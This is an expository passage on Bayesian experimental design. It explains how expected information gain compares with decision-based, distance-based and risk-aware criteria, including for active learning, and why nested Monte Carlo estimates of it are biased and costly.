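Suppose treating a healthy person incurs a loss of 1 and leaving a sick person untreated incurs a loss of 4. Before the test, the expected loss is 0.95 with treatment and 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 without it, so the doctor does not treat. After a positive result, the expected loss is 0.5 with treatment and 2 without it, so the doctor treats. The naive measure gives this result a value of −0.3 because the expected loss has risen from 0.2 to 0.5. But without the result the doctor would have left the patient untreated, at an expected loss of 2, so DeGroot's measure gives it a value of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. A negative result has a value of 0 by DeGroot's measure because it does not change the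 decision, and 0.2 by the naive measure. Averaged over everyone tested, both measures give 0.15, since 0.1 × 1.5 equals 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.3. The choice of measure changes the value of a single result but never the ranking of experiments.

For the logarithmic reward, DeGroot's measure of a single result is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, which Good had called the expected weight of evidence in 1950. By this measure, a positive test is worth 1.20 bits and a negative test 0.07 bits. The average is 0.186 bits, the same as the average drop in entropy.

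Roche and Shogenji reach the same formula from philosophy. They argue that the usual reading of mutual information, as an expected reduction in uncertainty, fits badly with the idea that more information puts us in a better epistemic position. Suppose the first of five hypotheses has a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.1 each, and an experiment swaps the probabilities of the first two. Scientists would count this as a major finding, but the entropy does not change. The divergence between the old and new distributions is 1.29 bits. They argue that reading information as divergence is not enough either, because there are many ways to measure the distance between two distributions and no obvious reason to prefer this one. They propose to read mutual information as the expected reduction in inaccuracy. After the result, one calculates the expected inaccuracy of the old distribution and subtracts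 that of the new one. With the logarithmic score as the measure of inaccuracy, the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the reason for preferring that score is again that no other is both strictly proper and local. Their account therefore explains why single results never carry negative information, but it rests on the same premise as Bernardo's.

Psychologists had already argued over this point. In 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater used expected information gain to defend people's choices in the Wason selection task, a reasoning puzzle in which most participants turn over an apparently useless card. Jonathan Evans and David Over objected that a reduction in uncertainty can't measure the value of an observation, and Oaksford and Chater switched to the Kullback–Leibler divergence in their reply. The two measures have the same average, so the switch didn't change which card their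 account ranks as best.

The divergences for successive results do not generally add up to the divergence for the results taken together. Suppose that the patient with the positive result takes a second, perfect test, which shows no disease. The first result was worth 1.20 bits, and the second, which moved the probability from 50% to 0, was worth 1 bit. But the overall move from 5% to 0 is worth only 0.07 bits. For such cases DeGroot introduced retrospective information, which is calculated for each step using the final belief. Information can be negative only in this retrospective sense. The positive result was worth −0.93 bits because it moved the doctor away from the truth, and the second was worth +1 bit, so the sum is 0.07 bits.

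### Why additivity does not single out entropy

Expected information adds up across successive experiments for every measure in the general scheme, not only for entropy. DeGroot proves this, and attributes to Lindley's 1956 paper the claim that additivity characterises the logarithmic measure. The expected information from the first experiment is the average of V after it, minus V at the start. The expected further information from the second is the average of V after both, minus the average of V after the first. When the two are added, the average of V after the first experiment cancels. With the quadratic score, testing a mixture of wells 1 and 2, then a mixture of wells 1 and 3, raises the expected sum of squares from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 1, so the gains of 0.25 and 0.5 add up to the total of 0.75.

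Symmetry is a better candidate. Mutual information treats target and outcome alike, but Roche and Shogenji show that the corresponding quantity for the quadratic score does not. In the error-free test of a single well, learning the result raises the expected sum of squared probabilities for the wells by 0.25, while learning which well is bad raises the sum for the result from 0.625 to 1, a gain of 0.375. Both gains are 0.811 bits when measured by EIG. Symmetry is a computational advantage, but it is hard to see why a scientist who wants to learn about wells should require it in principle.

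### Where all the measures agree

Some comparisons between experiments do not depend on the measure. If one experiment ranks above another in Blackwell's sense, it scores at least as high under every convex V and every prior. When the noise level is known, the heavier weight on the spring ranks above the lighter one in this sense, so an experimenter can use it without deciding between entropy and variance.

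The guarantee holds only on average. DeGroot gives an example with two hypotheses, under which a measurement X is spread evenly between 0 and 3 or evenly between 1 and 4. Two times in three, X falls between 1 and 3, where it is equally likely under both hypotheses and so gives no information. A reading outside that range identifies the true hypothesis. Suppose the instrument records only whether X is above 2. This cruder record is a function of X, so it can't be better on average, and if the two hypotheses start out equally likely, its EIG is 0.082 bits against 0.333 for the full measurement. But it always shifts the belief a little, whereas the full measurement usually leaves it unchanged. Someone who wanted the best chance of learning at least something would choose the cruder instrument.

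Ginebra's essential requirement for any measure of the information in an experiment is that it agree with Blackwell's ordering. Every measure that meets this requirement describes how widely the posterior varies across possible outcomes, since an experiment that never changes the posterior provides no information. This class of measures is wider than DeGroot's and includes some that do not have the form of prior uncertainty minus expected posterior uncertainty. Ginebra also argues that information about an unknown quantity has many dimensions, so a single number captures only the aspect its user cares about most.

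For linear models with normal noise of known variance, Ginebra reports a theorem by Hansen and Torgersen: one experiment ranks at least as high as another in Blackwell's sense exactly when the first's Fisher information matrix minus the second's has no negative eigenvalues. For the two readings of a straight line, neither placing them at opposite ends nor taking both at x = 1 passes this test against the other, so neither design is better for every purpose. If the intercept, the slope and the noise all have variance 1, EIG favours opposite ends. But taking both readings at x = 1 is better for someone who only wants the height of the line there, because it leaves that height with a variance of 0.4, compared with 0.67 for readings at opposite ends.

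## When is the most informative experiment not the most useful one?

Suppose an infection has eight equally likely strains, one for each combination of three yes-or-no traits. One trait is resistance to the standard drug, and the other two are genetic markers that don't affect treatment. A doctor has to choose between the standard drug, which works only on non-resistant strains, and an alternative, which works only on resistant ones. Without a test, either drug has a 50% chance of working.

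The laboratory can run a genetic test or a culture test. The genetic test reveals both markers with certainty, which narrows eight strains to two and yields 2 bits of information about the strain, but the doctor's chance of choosing the right drug stays at 50%. The culture test reports resistance with 90% accuracy. It yields only 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, but it raises the chance of choosing the right drug to 90%. If the target is the strain, the genetic test has almost four times the EIG of the culture test, even though only the culture test helps the doctor choose a drug.

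The doctor can correct this by making resistance the target instead of the strain. The genetic test's EIG then falls to 0, while the culture test's stays at 0.531 bits.

### Nuisance parameters

Statisticians call an unknown that the model needs but the experimenter does not care about a nuisance parameter. Let φ be the quantity of interest and ψ the nuisance parameters. To calculate EIG about φ alone, the experimenter first averages the likelihood over the nuisance parameters,

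p(y|φ,ξ) = E[ p(y|φ,ψ,ξ) ], averaging over ψ given φ,

and then uses the result in place of the ordinary likelihood.

The earlier example was a straight line with an unknown intercept and slope, and all variances equal to 1. The EIG about both parameters from a single reading at a point x was 0.55 nats at the ends of the range and 0.35 in the middle. If only the intercept matters, the unknown slope acts as extra noise with variance x², and the EIG becomes ½ ln((2 + x²)/(1 + x²)). This is 0.35 nats in the middle and 0.20 at the ends, so the best place to take the reading moves from the ends to the middle.

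The joint EIG at an end of the range is the 0.20 nats about the intercept plus a further 0.35 about the slope once the intercept is known. In general, an experiment can have a high joint EIG while providing no information about the parameters of interest. Fixing a nuisance parameter at its best guess does not solve this problem. An experimenter who wants to learn the slope and treats the intercept as known will calculate that a reading at x = 1 provides 0.35 nats about the slope, when it provides only 0.20.

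*Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning* (2025) traces the idea of aiming an experiment at a chosen quantity to Bernardo's 1979 paper. This approach requires the experimenter to know which quantity matters, and averaging over nuisance parameters adds computation.

### Parameters and predictions in active learning

Machine learning offers a large-scale example of the wrong target. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples a person should label, so that a model can learn from as few labels as possible. The design is the input x, such as an image, and the outcome is its label y. A popular way to choose, known as BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), is to pick the input whose label has the highest EIG about the model's parameters θ:

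BALD(x) = H[p(y|x)] − E[ H[p(y|x,θ)] ]

The score is high when many parameter settings fit the data so far and make confident but conflicting predictions about x. David MacKay proposed the criterion for active learning in 1992, and Neil Houlsby and colleagues popularised it under its present name in 2011.

Most users of such a model care about its predictions rather than its parameters. In a linear model, learning about one usually means learning about the other, but in a neural network with many redundant parameters, learning about the parameters may reveal little about the predictions. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme case. The model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves in which the heights at two inputs are strongly correlated only if the inputs are close. The user wants to predict the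 curve between 0 and 1, but the algorithm takes noisy readings at M, 2M and so on up to M². With M = 10, each of the ten readings gives about 0.35 nats of information about the curve, for a total of 3.5, but the correlation between the nearest reading and any point of interest is below 10⁻³⁵. As M grows, the total information about the curve goes to infinity while the information about the predictions goes to zero.

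Their alternative is the expected predictive information gain (EPIG), which makes the target a future prediction. The user specifies a distribution of inputs x* that the model will have to deal with, and EPIG measures how much the label of x should reduce uncertainty about the label y* of a random x*:

EPIG(x) = E[ H[p(y*|x*)] − H[p(y*|x*,x,y)] ]

In one experiment, a model learned to separate two classes of points on a plane from 50 labels. As the pool of candidate points grew from 100 to 100,000, the model that used BALD became less accurate. Larger pools contain more outlying points, and BALD tends to select these even though the model will rarely have to classify similar points. With the largest pool, BALD did much worse than random selection over 100 runs, while EPIG did not have this problem.

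The advantage was smaller on ordinary data. EPIG beat BALD on some of three standard classification problems, which used telescope readings, satellite images and speech recordings, and matched it on the rest. On images of handwritten digits, it beat both BALD and random selection in three versions of the task. The gap was widest when the model only had to tell 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG performed about as well when the algorithm did not know the target inputs and used the pool in their place. These are small problems by current standards, and EPIG takes more computation than BALD in classification.

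MacKay had also proposed, in 1992, measuring the average information gained about predictions at a fixed set of inputs, but Bickford Smith and colleagues note that this criterion received surprisingly little attention. BALD has since come to be interpreted as a measure of "epistemic" uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that more data could remove. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) argue that BALD is only an estimate of that quantity and can be highly inaccurate. They think it is often better to interpret BALD as an approximate measure of how much the model will learn about its parameters from the next few labels.

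### Information that changes no decision

An experiment can be informative about the right quantity and still be useless for a decision. Suppose 5% of patients have a disease, and treating a healthy patient is exactly as bad as leaving a sick one untreated. The doctor should then treat anyone whose probability of disease is above 50%. A test comes back positive for 60% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. A positive result therefore triples the odds of disease from 1:19 to 3:19, which is a probability of 13.6%. A negative result lowers the probability to 2.6%. The doctor will not treat in either case, so the test has no value for this decision.

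Another test finds only 10% of sick patients but never gives a false positive. Its result will usually be negative, but a positive result shows that the patient has the disease and leads to treatment.

| Test | EIG (bits) | Highest probability of disease after the test | Patients who get the wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| Finds 60% of cases, 20% false alarms | 0.026 | 13.6% | 5% |
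| Finds 10% of cases, no false alarms | 0.022 | 100% | 4.5% |

The test with the higher EIG helps nobody. EIG does not account for the threshold at which the doctor would act, and redefining the target would not fix this, because the disease is already the right target.

The remedy is to include the decision in the criterion, as DeGroot's scheme does. The experimenter chooses the design with the smallest expected loss, assuming they will take the best action after each outcome. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues argue that machine learning should adopt this scheme generally and let the loss determine the measure of uncertainty.

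The difficulty is computational, because the best action has to be found separately for every simulated outcome of every design. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth, 2026) shows that this search is unnecessary when the loss is a Bregman divergence, which measures the gap between a convex function and its tangent. This large family includes squared error, the logarithmic loss and some losses that penalise overestimates more than underestimates. For these losses the best action is a posterior mean, if necessary of a transformed quantity. The user can also weight each value of the target by how much errors there matter, and the best action is then a weighted mean.

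In one of their tests, an algorithm learned a curve from noisy readings and chose where to take 25 of them. The weighted loss counted errors more heavily where the curve was high. The table gives average losses over 25 runs.

| Rule for choosing readings | Squared error | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.92 | 343 |
| Largest expected drop in variance | 0.34 | 107 |
| Largest expected drop in weighted variance | 1.59 | 72 |

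Each rule did best on the loss it was built for. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern on real data, including house prices and the resistance of yacht hulls. In classification, a weighted version of EPIG lowered the weighted loss when two classes counted 50 times as much as the others. All of these rules choose one reading at a time without planning ahead.

*Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (Go, Qian and Yoon, 2026) introduces GoBOED, a method for choosing experiments when the decision has constraints as well as losses. In one of the paper's simulations, a health authority can count infections on a single day of an epidemic and must then set quarantine rates that cost the economy as little as possible while meeting the constraints with 90% probability. For each candidate day, GoBOED simulates counts, approximates the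 posterior with a neural network, solves the quarantine problem for each count, and averages the resulting costs. EIG was highest on day 5, but the average cost was lowest, and nearly flat, from about day 7 to day 11.

In a second simulation, the experimenter takes one blood sample and then chooses the smallest dose of a drug that reaches a target concentration with 80% probability. EIG was highest at hour 17. The dose was close to its minimum for samples between about hours 15 and 23 and lowest around hours 22 and 23, so the two criteria disagreed only mildly. The method currently plans a single experiment and requires a convex decision problem. One weakness of the tests is how Go and colleagues handled simulated cases in which no quarantine rate or dose satisfied the constraints. They assigned those cases the average cost of the others, which makes them look no worse than average, even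 though an outcome that leaves the authority with no acceptable policy may be the one it most needs to avoid.

A compromise is to keep entropy but make the best decision the target. Louis Filstroff and colleagues proposed this for problems such as choosing a treatment for a new patient. The experimenter calculates the probability that each option is the best one and selects data to reduce the entropy of that distribution. This requires a ranking of the options under each possible truth but no thresholds. Because the method ignores how much better one option is than another, it can still favor useless experiments. In the 5% example, treating is the best decision exactly when the patient is sick, so information about the best decision is the same as information about the disease, and the useless test still has the higher score. If two treatments are almost equally good, there may be nearly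 a full bit of uncertainty about which is better, although resolving it would be worth almost nothing.

Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, account for a variable that may shift after the decision, such as a patient's cholesterol. They look for the option with the best worst-case result over a range of shifts. In simulations with three options, the original criterion could quickly lead to confidence in a choice that a small shift would overturn. The robust version did better on average and in the worst cases, provided the user could name the variable and the range.

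EIG can be useful even when the decision is known. Suppose the doctor could repeat the weaker test, with independent errors. One or two positive results would not justify treatment, but three would multiply the odds of disease by 27 and raise its probability to 59%. Giving the test three times and treating only after three positives would reduce wrong decisions from 5% to 4.68%. A planner who values each test by its immediate effect on the decision would give the first test no value and never start testing. Under EIG, the first test counts as progress, as in the game of guessing a number.

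### Distances between values

EIG is based on the logarithmic score, so it does not account for how far a wrong answer is from the truth. Suppose a pipeline has a leak at kilometre 1, 2, 101 or 102, each equally likely. One test shows whether the leak is near the start or the end of the line, and another shows whether the kilometre number is odd or even. Both tests leave two equally likely places, so both have an EIG of 1 bit. But the two places are 1 km apart after the first test and 100 km apart after the second, so the first is more useful to an engineer who has to send out a repair crew.

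The same proportional gain in precision also adds the same amount to EIG at every scale. Cutting the standard deviation of a normal posterior to a tenth adds 2.3 nats, whether it falls from 1 km to 100 m or from 1 mm to 0.1 mm.

Several recent proposals replace the logarithm with a distance. Optimal transport treats probability distributions as piles of earth, and the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work, in mass times distance, needed to reshape one pile into the other. For the leak, turning the prior into the posterior after the start-or-end test moves half of the probability 100 km, so the Wasserstein distance is 50 km. After the odd-or-even test, half of the probability moves 1 km, so the distance is 0.5 km. In 2025, Tapio Helin, Youssef Marzouk and a colleague proposed choosing the experiment with the greatest expected Wasserstein distance between prior and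 posterior. Their work was mainly theoretical.

Kerrigan, Naesseth and Rainforth (2025), in *A Geometric Approach to Optimal Experimental Design*, define a related quantity, mutual transport dependence. Like mutual information, it measures how far the target and outcome are from being independent, but it does so by the work needed to turn their joint distribution into the one they would have if they were independent. The user chooses the cost of moving from one pair of values to another. One can estimate it without calculating a likelihood, by simulating pairs of targets and outcomes and matching them at the lowest total cost.

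A simulation with a hidden source on a line shows how EIG and mutual transport dependence differ. The prior is centred on zero, and a sensor measures a signal that depends on its distance from the source. EIG is highest with the sensor at zero, but a reading there cannot distinguish a source on the left from one at the same distance on the right. Mutual transport dependence is highest with the sensor about 1.3 units to one side, where a reading usually can distinguish them.

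In another test, Kerrigan and colleagues had an algorithm choose ten pairs of shopping baskets for a simulated consumer to compare, to learn the parameters of the consumer's preferences. Over 50 runs, the average error in a parameter that governs how easily the consumer substitutes one good for another was 0.018 with their criterion, 0.047 with a standard estimate of EIG and 0.251 with random baskets. For some parameters, the results varied too much between runs for a firm conclusion. The EIG estimate also occasionally led to poor designs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the criterion. In a task of locating two sources with 25 readings, their criterion gave smaller errors than EIG for most of the run, but the two finished about level. A version of their criterion that gave extra weight to a critical region determined much sooner whether a source lay inside it, with no loss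 of overall accuracy.

### Rare events

In *Beyond Expected Information Gain*, Wu, Liang and Yang (2026) propose a broader family of distances, integral probability metrics. Each is defined by a set of test functions, and the distance between two distributions is the largest difference in average that any function in the set has between them. If the set contains every function with a slope of at most 1, the metric is the Wasserstein distance. Other sets give the maximum mean discrepancy, whose usual versions are bounded, and the energy distance.

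Wu and colleagues criticize EIG mainly for its sensitivity to rare events. They compare a standard normal distribution with one that has 1% of its probability moved to a narrow peak around 10. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the altered distribution from the original is about 0.46 nats, all of it due to the 1% that moved. A random sample of 1,000 values contains about ten from the peak, give or take three, so an estimate of the divergence can easily be off by 30%. Estimates of the other metrics change more gradually with the number of rare values. Wu and colleagues also prove that, for a bounded metric, a small error in the likelihood changes a design's value by at most an amount proportional to that error. EIG has no such guarantee, because its logarithm can change by any amount when a model gives almost zero probability to something that happens.

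The evidence that these metrics lead to better experiments is weaker. In a model of a consumer's preferences with 81 possible designs, the Wasserstein criterion took 0.3 seconds per design and EIG took 14, but the EIG method included a slow density-estimation step that other estimators avoid. Eleven designs reached at least 80% of the best Wasserstein value, while only two reached 80% of the best EIG. When Wu and colleagues searched only every eighth design, they lost 5% of the available range on the Wasserstein criterion and 23% on EIG. However, they measured each loss on the criterion's own scale, where a criterion with a flat peak will always lose little, so the smaller loss does not show that the chosen experiment teaches the experimenter more.

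In a more telling example, an experimenter can measure eight of 32 unknown quantities. Each lies close to either +μ or −μ, with a spread of 0.35, and the instrument records its square plus noise. A measurement reduces the spread to about 0.025 when μ is 4 and to about 0.1 when μ is 1, but reveals almost nothing when μ is 0.1. An even design measures eight quantities with μ = 1, and a mixed design measures four with μ = 4 and four with μ = 0.1. The mixed design has the higher EIG, at 11.6 nats against 10.0, because of its extra precision on four quantities. The even design scores higher on the squared Wasserstein criterion, at 1.34 against 1.10, because reducing a spread from 0.1 to 0.025 moves probability only a short distance.

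Unlike EIG, distance-based criteria depend on units and labels. An engineer who records the position of a leak on a logarithmic scale may choose a different test. The default cost in mutual transport dependence adds squared distances in the target to squared distances in the outcome, so the units of the instrument can matter too. Kerrigan and colleagues present this dependence as an advantage because it lets the experimenter say which errors matter, but it helps only if the experimenter has a view on that. When they measured distance on a transformed scale in the shopping test, the average error in the consumer's elasticity of substitution fell from 1.77 to 0.53, but the average error in another parameter rose from 3.7 to 10.9, with large variation between runs.

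The expected Fisher information from the previous section is another replacement for entropy. It is fast enough that Prangle and colleagues optimised hundreds of measurement locations in under a minute on a desktop computer. But it depends on units and has no diminishing returns. The Fisher information from independent measurements adds up, so a tenth reading at the same place counts for as much as the first. The criterion is therefore highest when every measurement repeats the single best one, which is why maximising it puts all of them at hour 24 in Overstall's example.

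### Experiments that might disappoint

Like any average, EIG can hide a wide range of results. Shen and Huan (2026), in *Mean-Variance Risk-Aware Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models*, subtract a penalty for variability:

J(ξ) = EIG(ξ) − λ Var(ξ)

Here Var is the variance, over possible outcomes, of the divergence between posterior and prior, and λ sets how much the experimenter dislikes risk. In one of their examples, the design is a number between 0 and 1. The design 1 has a slightly higher EIG than the design 0.2, but its information gain varies far more, because the response at 1 is steep for some values of the target and almost flat for others. With λ = 0.2 the criterion favours the design 0.2, and with λ = 1 the design 1 is the worst. In a second example, a single sensor is used to locate a source of pollution in a square. EIG is highest in the corners, but a corner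 sensor gives little information if the source is far away. As λ grows, the best position moves to the middle of an edge and then towards the interior.

A variance penalty penalizes an experiment for the chance of an unusually large information gain, and can even make a free experiment look harmful. In the town with four wells, the gain from testing one well alone was either 2 bits or 0.415, with a mean of 0.811 and a variance of 0.471. With λ = 2 the score is −0.13, so the criterion ranks this test below no test, although the town can't lose by learning the result. Shen and Huan acknowledge that their criterion lacks some of the properties that theorists expect of a risk measure, and leave alternatives such as the average over the worst outcomes to future work.

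### When nobody knows the stakes

Each of these remedies requires the experimenter to specify something EIG does not need, such as a loss, a threshold, a distance or an attitude to risk. Bernardo's defence of EIG was meant for scientists who cannot specify such things, like the physicist who does not know how others will use a measurement. Prangle and colleagues agree that eliciting a utility function for each application would be ideal but say that it is rarely feasible.

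Misjudging which errors matter most can also lead to a poor design. In the curve-learning test, the rule built for the weighted loss did best on that loss, but on ordinary squared error it did worse than choosing readings at random. Data collected for one decision may therefore be poorly suited to the next.

EIG does offer a limited guarantee to people whose purposes are unknown. Suppose that someone's utility always lies between 0 and 1. After a result, switching from the old best decision to the new one changes the utility by some amount g(θ) between −1 and 1. Under the old beliefs the average of g cannot be above zero, or the person would have switched already. The value of the result is the average of g under the new beliefs, so it is at most the difference between the two averages. That difference is at most twice the largest gap between the probabilities that the old and new beliefs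 give to any event. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that this gap is at most the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Averaging over results gives

expected gain in utility ≤ √(2 × EIG), with EIG in nats.

An experiment with a very low EIG is therefore nearly worthless for every decision of this kind, but a high EIG does not guarantee that an experiment is useful. The genetic test had an EIG of 2 bits and was worth nothing to the doctor.

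## Why is expected information gain hard to compute?

Most scientific models are more complicated than the wells and the spring. In one kind of drug study, a patient swallows a single dose and a doctor measures the drug's concentration in 15 blood samples over 24 hours. The design is the set of sampling times. The target consists of three unknowns: how fast the body absorbs the drug, how fast it eliminates it, and the volume through which the drug spreads. A computer can easily draw values for these unknowns from the prior, simulate 15 readings and calculate their likelihood. But no formula gives the EIG, and the standard way of estimating an average does not work for it.

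### A logarithm in the way

That standard way is the Monte Carlo method, which draws many random cases from a model and averages the results. Its typical error shrinks as 1/√N for N draws, so an answer ten times as accurate takes a hundred times the work. EIG is an average too:

EIG(ξ) = E[ log p(y|θ,ξ) − log p(y|ξ) ]

We could simulate many pairs of target and outcome and average the bracket, but its second term is hard to compute. The first term is the likelihood, which the model supplies. The second is the marginal likelihood of the simulated outcome, which is itself an average over all possible values of the three unknowns. Simulated sets of 15 readings never repeat, so the computer must recompute this average for each set. Switching to the form of EIG that uses the posterior does not help, because the posterior has the same marginal likelihood in its denominator. Rainforth and colleagues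 call EIG "doubly intractable" for this reason.

Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017) prove in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* that when one average is nested inside another and the inner average enters the calculation linearly, a fixed number of inner draws per outcome is enough, even one. Each inner estimate is then poor, but the errors cancel over many outcomes. In expected information gain, the inner average is inside a logarithm, so the errors don't cancel. The logarithm falls further for an underestimate than it rises for an equally large overestimate.

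For example, in the mixed water test with 10% errors, the marginal likelihood of a positive report is 0.5. An estimate from one randomly drawn well is 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, which is right on average. But the base-2 logarithms of 0.9 and 0.1 average −1.74, whereas the logarithm of 0.5 is −1. The resulting estimate of EIG averages 1.27 bits, although the true value is 0.53 and no yes-or-no test can yield more than 1.

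### When the outcomes can be listed

If an experiment has only a few possible outcomes, the computer can list them. A survey question with five answers requires five marginal likelihoods, however many cases one simulates. Draw N targets from the prior, average the likelihood of each answer over all N draws to get an estimate p̂(y|ξ), and put it into the second form of EIG:

EIG(ξ) ≈ H[p̂(y|ξ)] − (1/N) Σ H[p(y|θₙ,ξ)]

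The logarithm still biases the estimate, this time slightly downward, but each marginal likelihood is now estimated from all N draws, so the bias becomes negligible as N grows. The mean squared error falls as 1/N, as in ordinary Monte Carlo. In a test on a model from psychology, Rainforth and colleagues confirmed that this method converges much faster than the general one described below.

The method becomes impractical when the list gets long. Ten yes-or-no questions asked together have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and thirty have more than a billion. Readings on a continuous scale, such as drug concentrations, cannot be listed at all.

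### Nested Monte Carlo

The general method, nested Monte Carlo, runs one simulation inside another:

1. Draw a target θ from the prior and simulate an outcome y from it.
2. Draw M new targets from the prior and average the likelihoods they give to y. Call this average p̂(y).
3. Record log p(y|θ,ξ) − log p̂(y).
4. Repeat the first three steps N times and average the records.

The total computation C is about N × M likelihood calculations. For any finite M, the estimate of EIG is too high on average. The inner average p̂(y) is correct on average, but the logarithm is concave, so log p̂(y) is on average below log p(y|ξ), and the method subtracts this term.

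A short expansion gives the size of the bias. Write p̂(y) = p(y|ξ)(1 + δ), where δ is the relative error of the inner average. Its mean is zero, and its variance is V(y)/M, where V(y) is the variance of the ratio p(y|θ′,ξ)/p(y|ξ) when θ′ comes from the prior. For small δ, log(1 + δ) is about δ − δ²/2, which averages −V(y)/(2M). So the bias is approximately

bias ≈ E[V(y)] / (2M)

Doubling the number of inner samples, M, halves the bias of the nested Monte Carlo estimator. Increasing the number of outer samples, N, does not change the bias, so with M fixed the estimate converges to the wrong value, as Rainforth and colleagues also found in their simulations.

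### The best way to divide the work

The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. The variance falls as 1/N and the bias as 1/M, so

mean squared error ≈ a/N + b/M²

where a and b depend on the experiment. K. J. Ryan had derived both rates in 2003 under some approximations, and Rainforth and colleagues proved them for nested estimates in general when the function applied to the inner average is smooth enough.

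Suppose the budget C = NM is fixed. Replacing N by C/M turns the mean squared error into aM/C + b/M². Its derivative with respect to M is a/C − 2b/M³, which is zero when M³ = 2bC/a. Since C = NM, this means that M² = 2bN/a, so the best M is proportional to √N. At this M, the error is 3b/M². Since M grows as the cube root of C, the error falls as C^(−2/3).

The square root of this quantity, the typical error, falls as C^(−1/3), compared with C^(−1/2) for ordinary Monte Carlo. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes a thousand times as much work with nested Monte Carlo, but only a hundred times as much with ordinary Monte Carlo.

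For the spring, let k = τ²x²/σ² be the signal-to-noise ratio, so that the EIG is ½ ln(1 + k). The constants are then a = k/(1 + k) and b = k²/4. With k = 3 and a budget of a million likelihood calculations, the best split is about 5,500 outcomes with 182 inner draws each, and the typical error is 0.014 nats. If a formula gave the marginal likelihood, a million draws would reduce the error to 0.0009 nats.

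The rule that M should grow as √N holds only for large budgets. In a test problem, Rainforth and colleagues wrote N as a power of the total budget. The best exponent was about 0.5 for a thousand samples and only 0.6 for ten million, below the theoretical 2/3. Smaller budgets should therefore include more inner draws than the rule suggests.

### Informative experiments are the hardest to score

Averaging V(y) over outcomes gives E[p(y|θ,ξ)/p(y|ξ)] − 1, where the expectation is over targets θ and outcomes y drawn jointly from the model. EIG is the average logarithm of the same ratio. The bias therefore depends on the average ratio, which grows much faster than the average logarithm as an experiment becomes more informative.

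In the spring example the average ratio is 1 + k, so the leading term of the bias is k/(2M). With M = 100 inner draws, this term is about 0.015 when k = 3 and the EIG is 0.693 nats, and about 0.5 when k = 99 and the EIG is 2.303 nats. Because 1 + k equals e raised to twice the EIG, each extra nat multiplies the term by about 7.4 when k is large.

The formula is too crude in the second case because it assumes that each inner average is close to its true value. For surprising outcomes, hardly any of the 100 draws land near the right target. A fuller calculation gives a bias of roughly 0.3 nats, mostly from the one outcome in twenty that lies more than two standard deviations from its prediction.

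Sometimes this bias does not affect the choice of design. For the spring, it grows with the weight, as the EIG does, so the heaviest weight still comes out best. But Huan and colleagues give an example of a linear model with normal noise and four unknowns, only some of which the experimenter wants to learn about. The bias was largest for the designs that narrowed the posterior most, and it hid which design was best. Using the same M for every design therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison.

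### Approximating the posterior

One way to avoid the inner simulation is to replace the posterior with a normal distribution. The Laplace approximation centres this distribution at the posterior's peak and sets its width from the curvature there, and the entropy of a normal distribution has a formula. Huan and colleagues describe a particularly fast version from 2013, which centres the approximation at the value of θ that generated the data. Its covariance matrix Σ(θ,ξ) then does not depend on y, and the double average becomes a single one:

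EIG(ξ) ≈ H[p(θ)] − E[ ½ log det(2πe Σ(θ,ξ)) ]

This approximation is exact for linear models with normal noise and a normal prior. In other models, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n if the experimenter repeats the whole experiment n times, because a posterior based on more data is usually closer to normal. With few repetitions the error can be large, and more computing does not reduce it.

The normal approximation can fail, as in the earlier example of a sensor whose reading does not show which side of it the source is on. The posterior then has two equal peaks, and a normal distribution fitted to one of them omits the uncertainty about the side, which is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The approximation therefore overstates the information gained from sensor positions that leave the side unknown.

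Importance sampling uses the same approximation but corrects for its errors. The trouble with nested Monte Carlo is that most inner draws land where the likelihood is negligible. When k = 99, only about 16% of prior draws lie within two noise standard deviations of a reading in the middle of the range. With six such unknowns, each measured separately, about one draw in 60,000 is close on all six. So the computer draws the inner targets from a distribution q(θ|y) that favours plausible values, and weights each draw to compensate:

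p̂(y) = (1/M) Σ p(y|θ′ₘ,ξ) p(θ′ₘ) / q(θ′ₘ|y)

If q were the exact posterior, every term in the sum would equal p(y|ξ), and one draw would suffice. In practice, q can be the Laplace approximation or a distribution learned by a neural network. A poor q requires more draws, but the estimate still converges to the true EIG as long as q covers every possible target.

Importance sampling also helps with a numerical problem. A computer rounds extremely small likelihoods to zero, and if it does so for every inner draw, it takes the logarithm of zero. The error-free water test can produce a zero even without rounding. With ten inner draws, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that none matches the result of the mixed test, which makes the estimate infinite. Better draws make such failures rarer and reduce the constants a and b, but they don't change how fast the required computation grows with the desired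 accuracy.

### Multilevel Monte Carlo

Goda, Hironaka and Iwamoto (2018), in *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of expected information gains*, improve the rate itself. They start from a cheap, badly biased estimate and then estimate the corrections separately. Let P₀ be the nested estimate with one inner draw, P₁ the estimate with two, P₂ with four, and so on, doubling each time. Then

E[P_L] = E[P₀] + E[P₁ − P₀] + E[P₂ − P₁] + … + E[P_L − P_(L−1)]

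because everything on the right cancels except the last estimate. For the mixed water test with 10% errors, the averages are as follows.

| Inner draws | Average estimate of EIG (bits) | Correction to the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 | |
| 2 | 0.90 | −0.37 |
| 4 | 0.69 | −0.21 |
| 8 | 0.60 | −0.09 |
| No limit (exact) | 0.53 | |

The first term takes little computation, so we can estimate it from many outcomes. The later corrections take a lot of computation, but they are small, so a few outcomes are enough for each.

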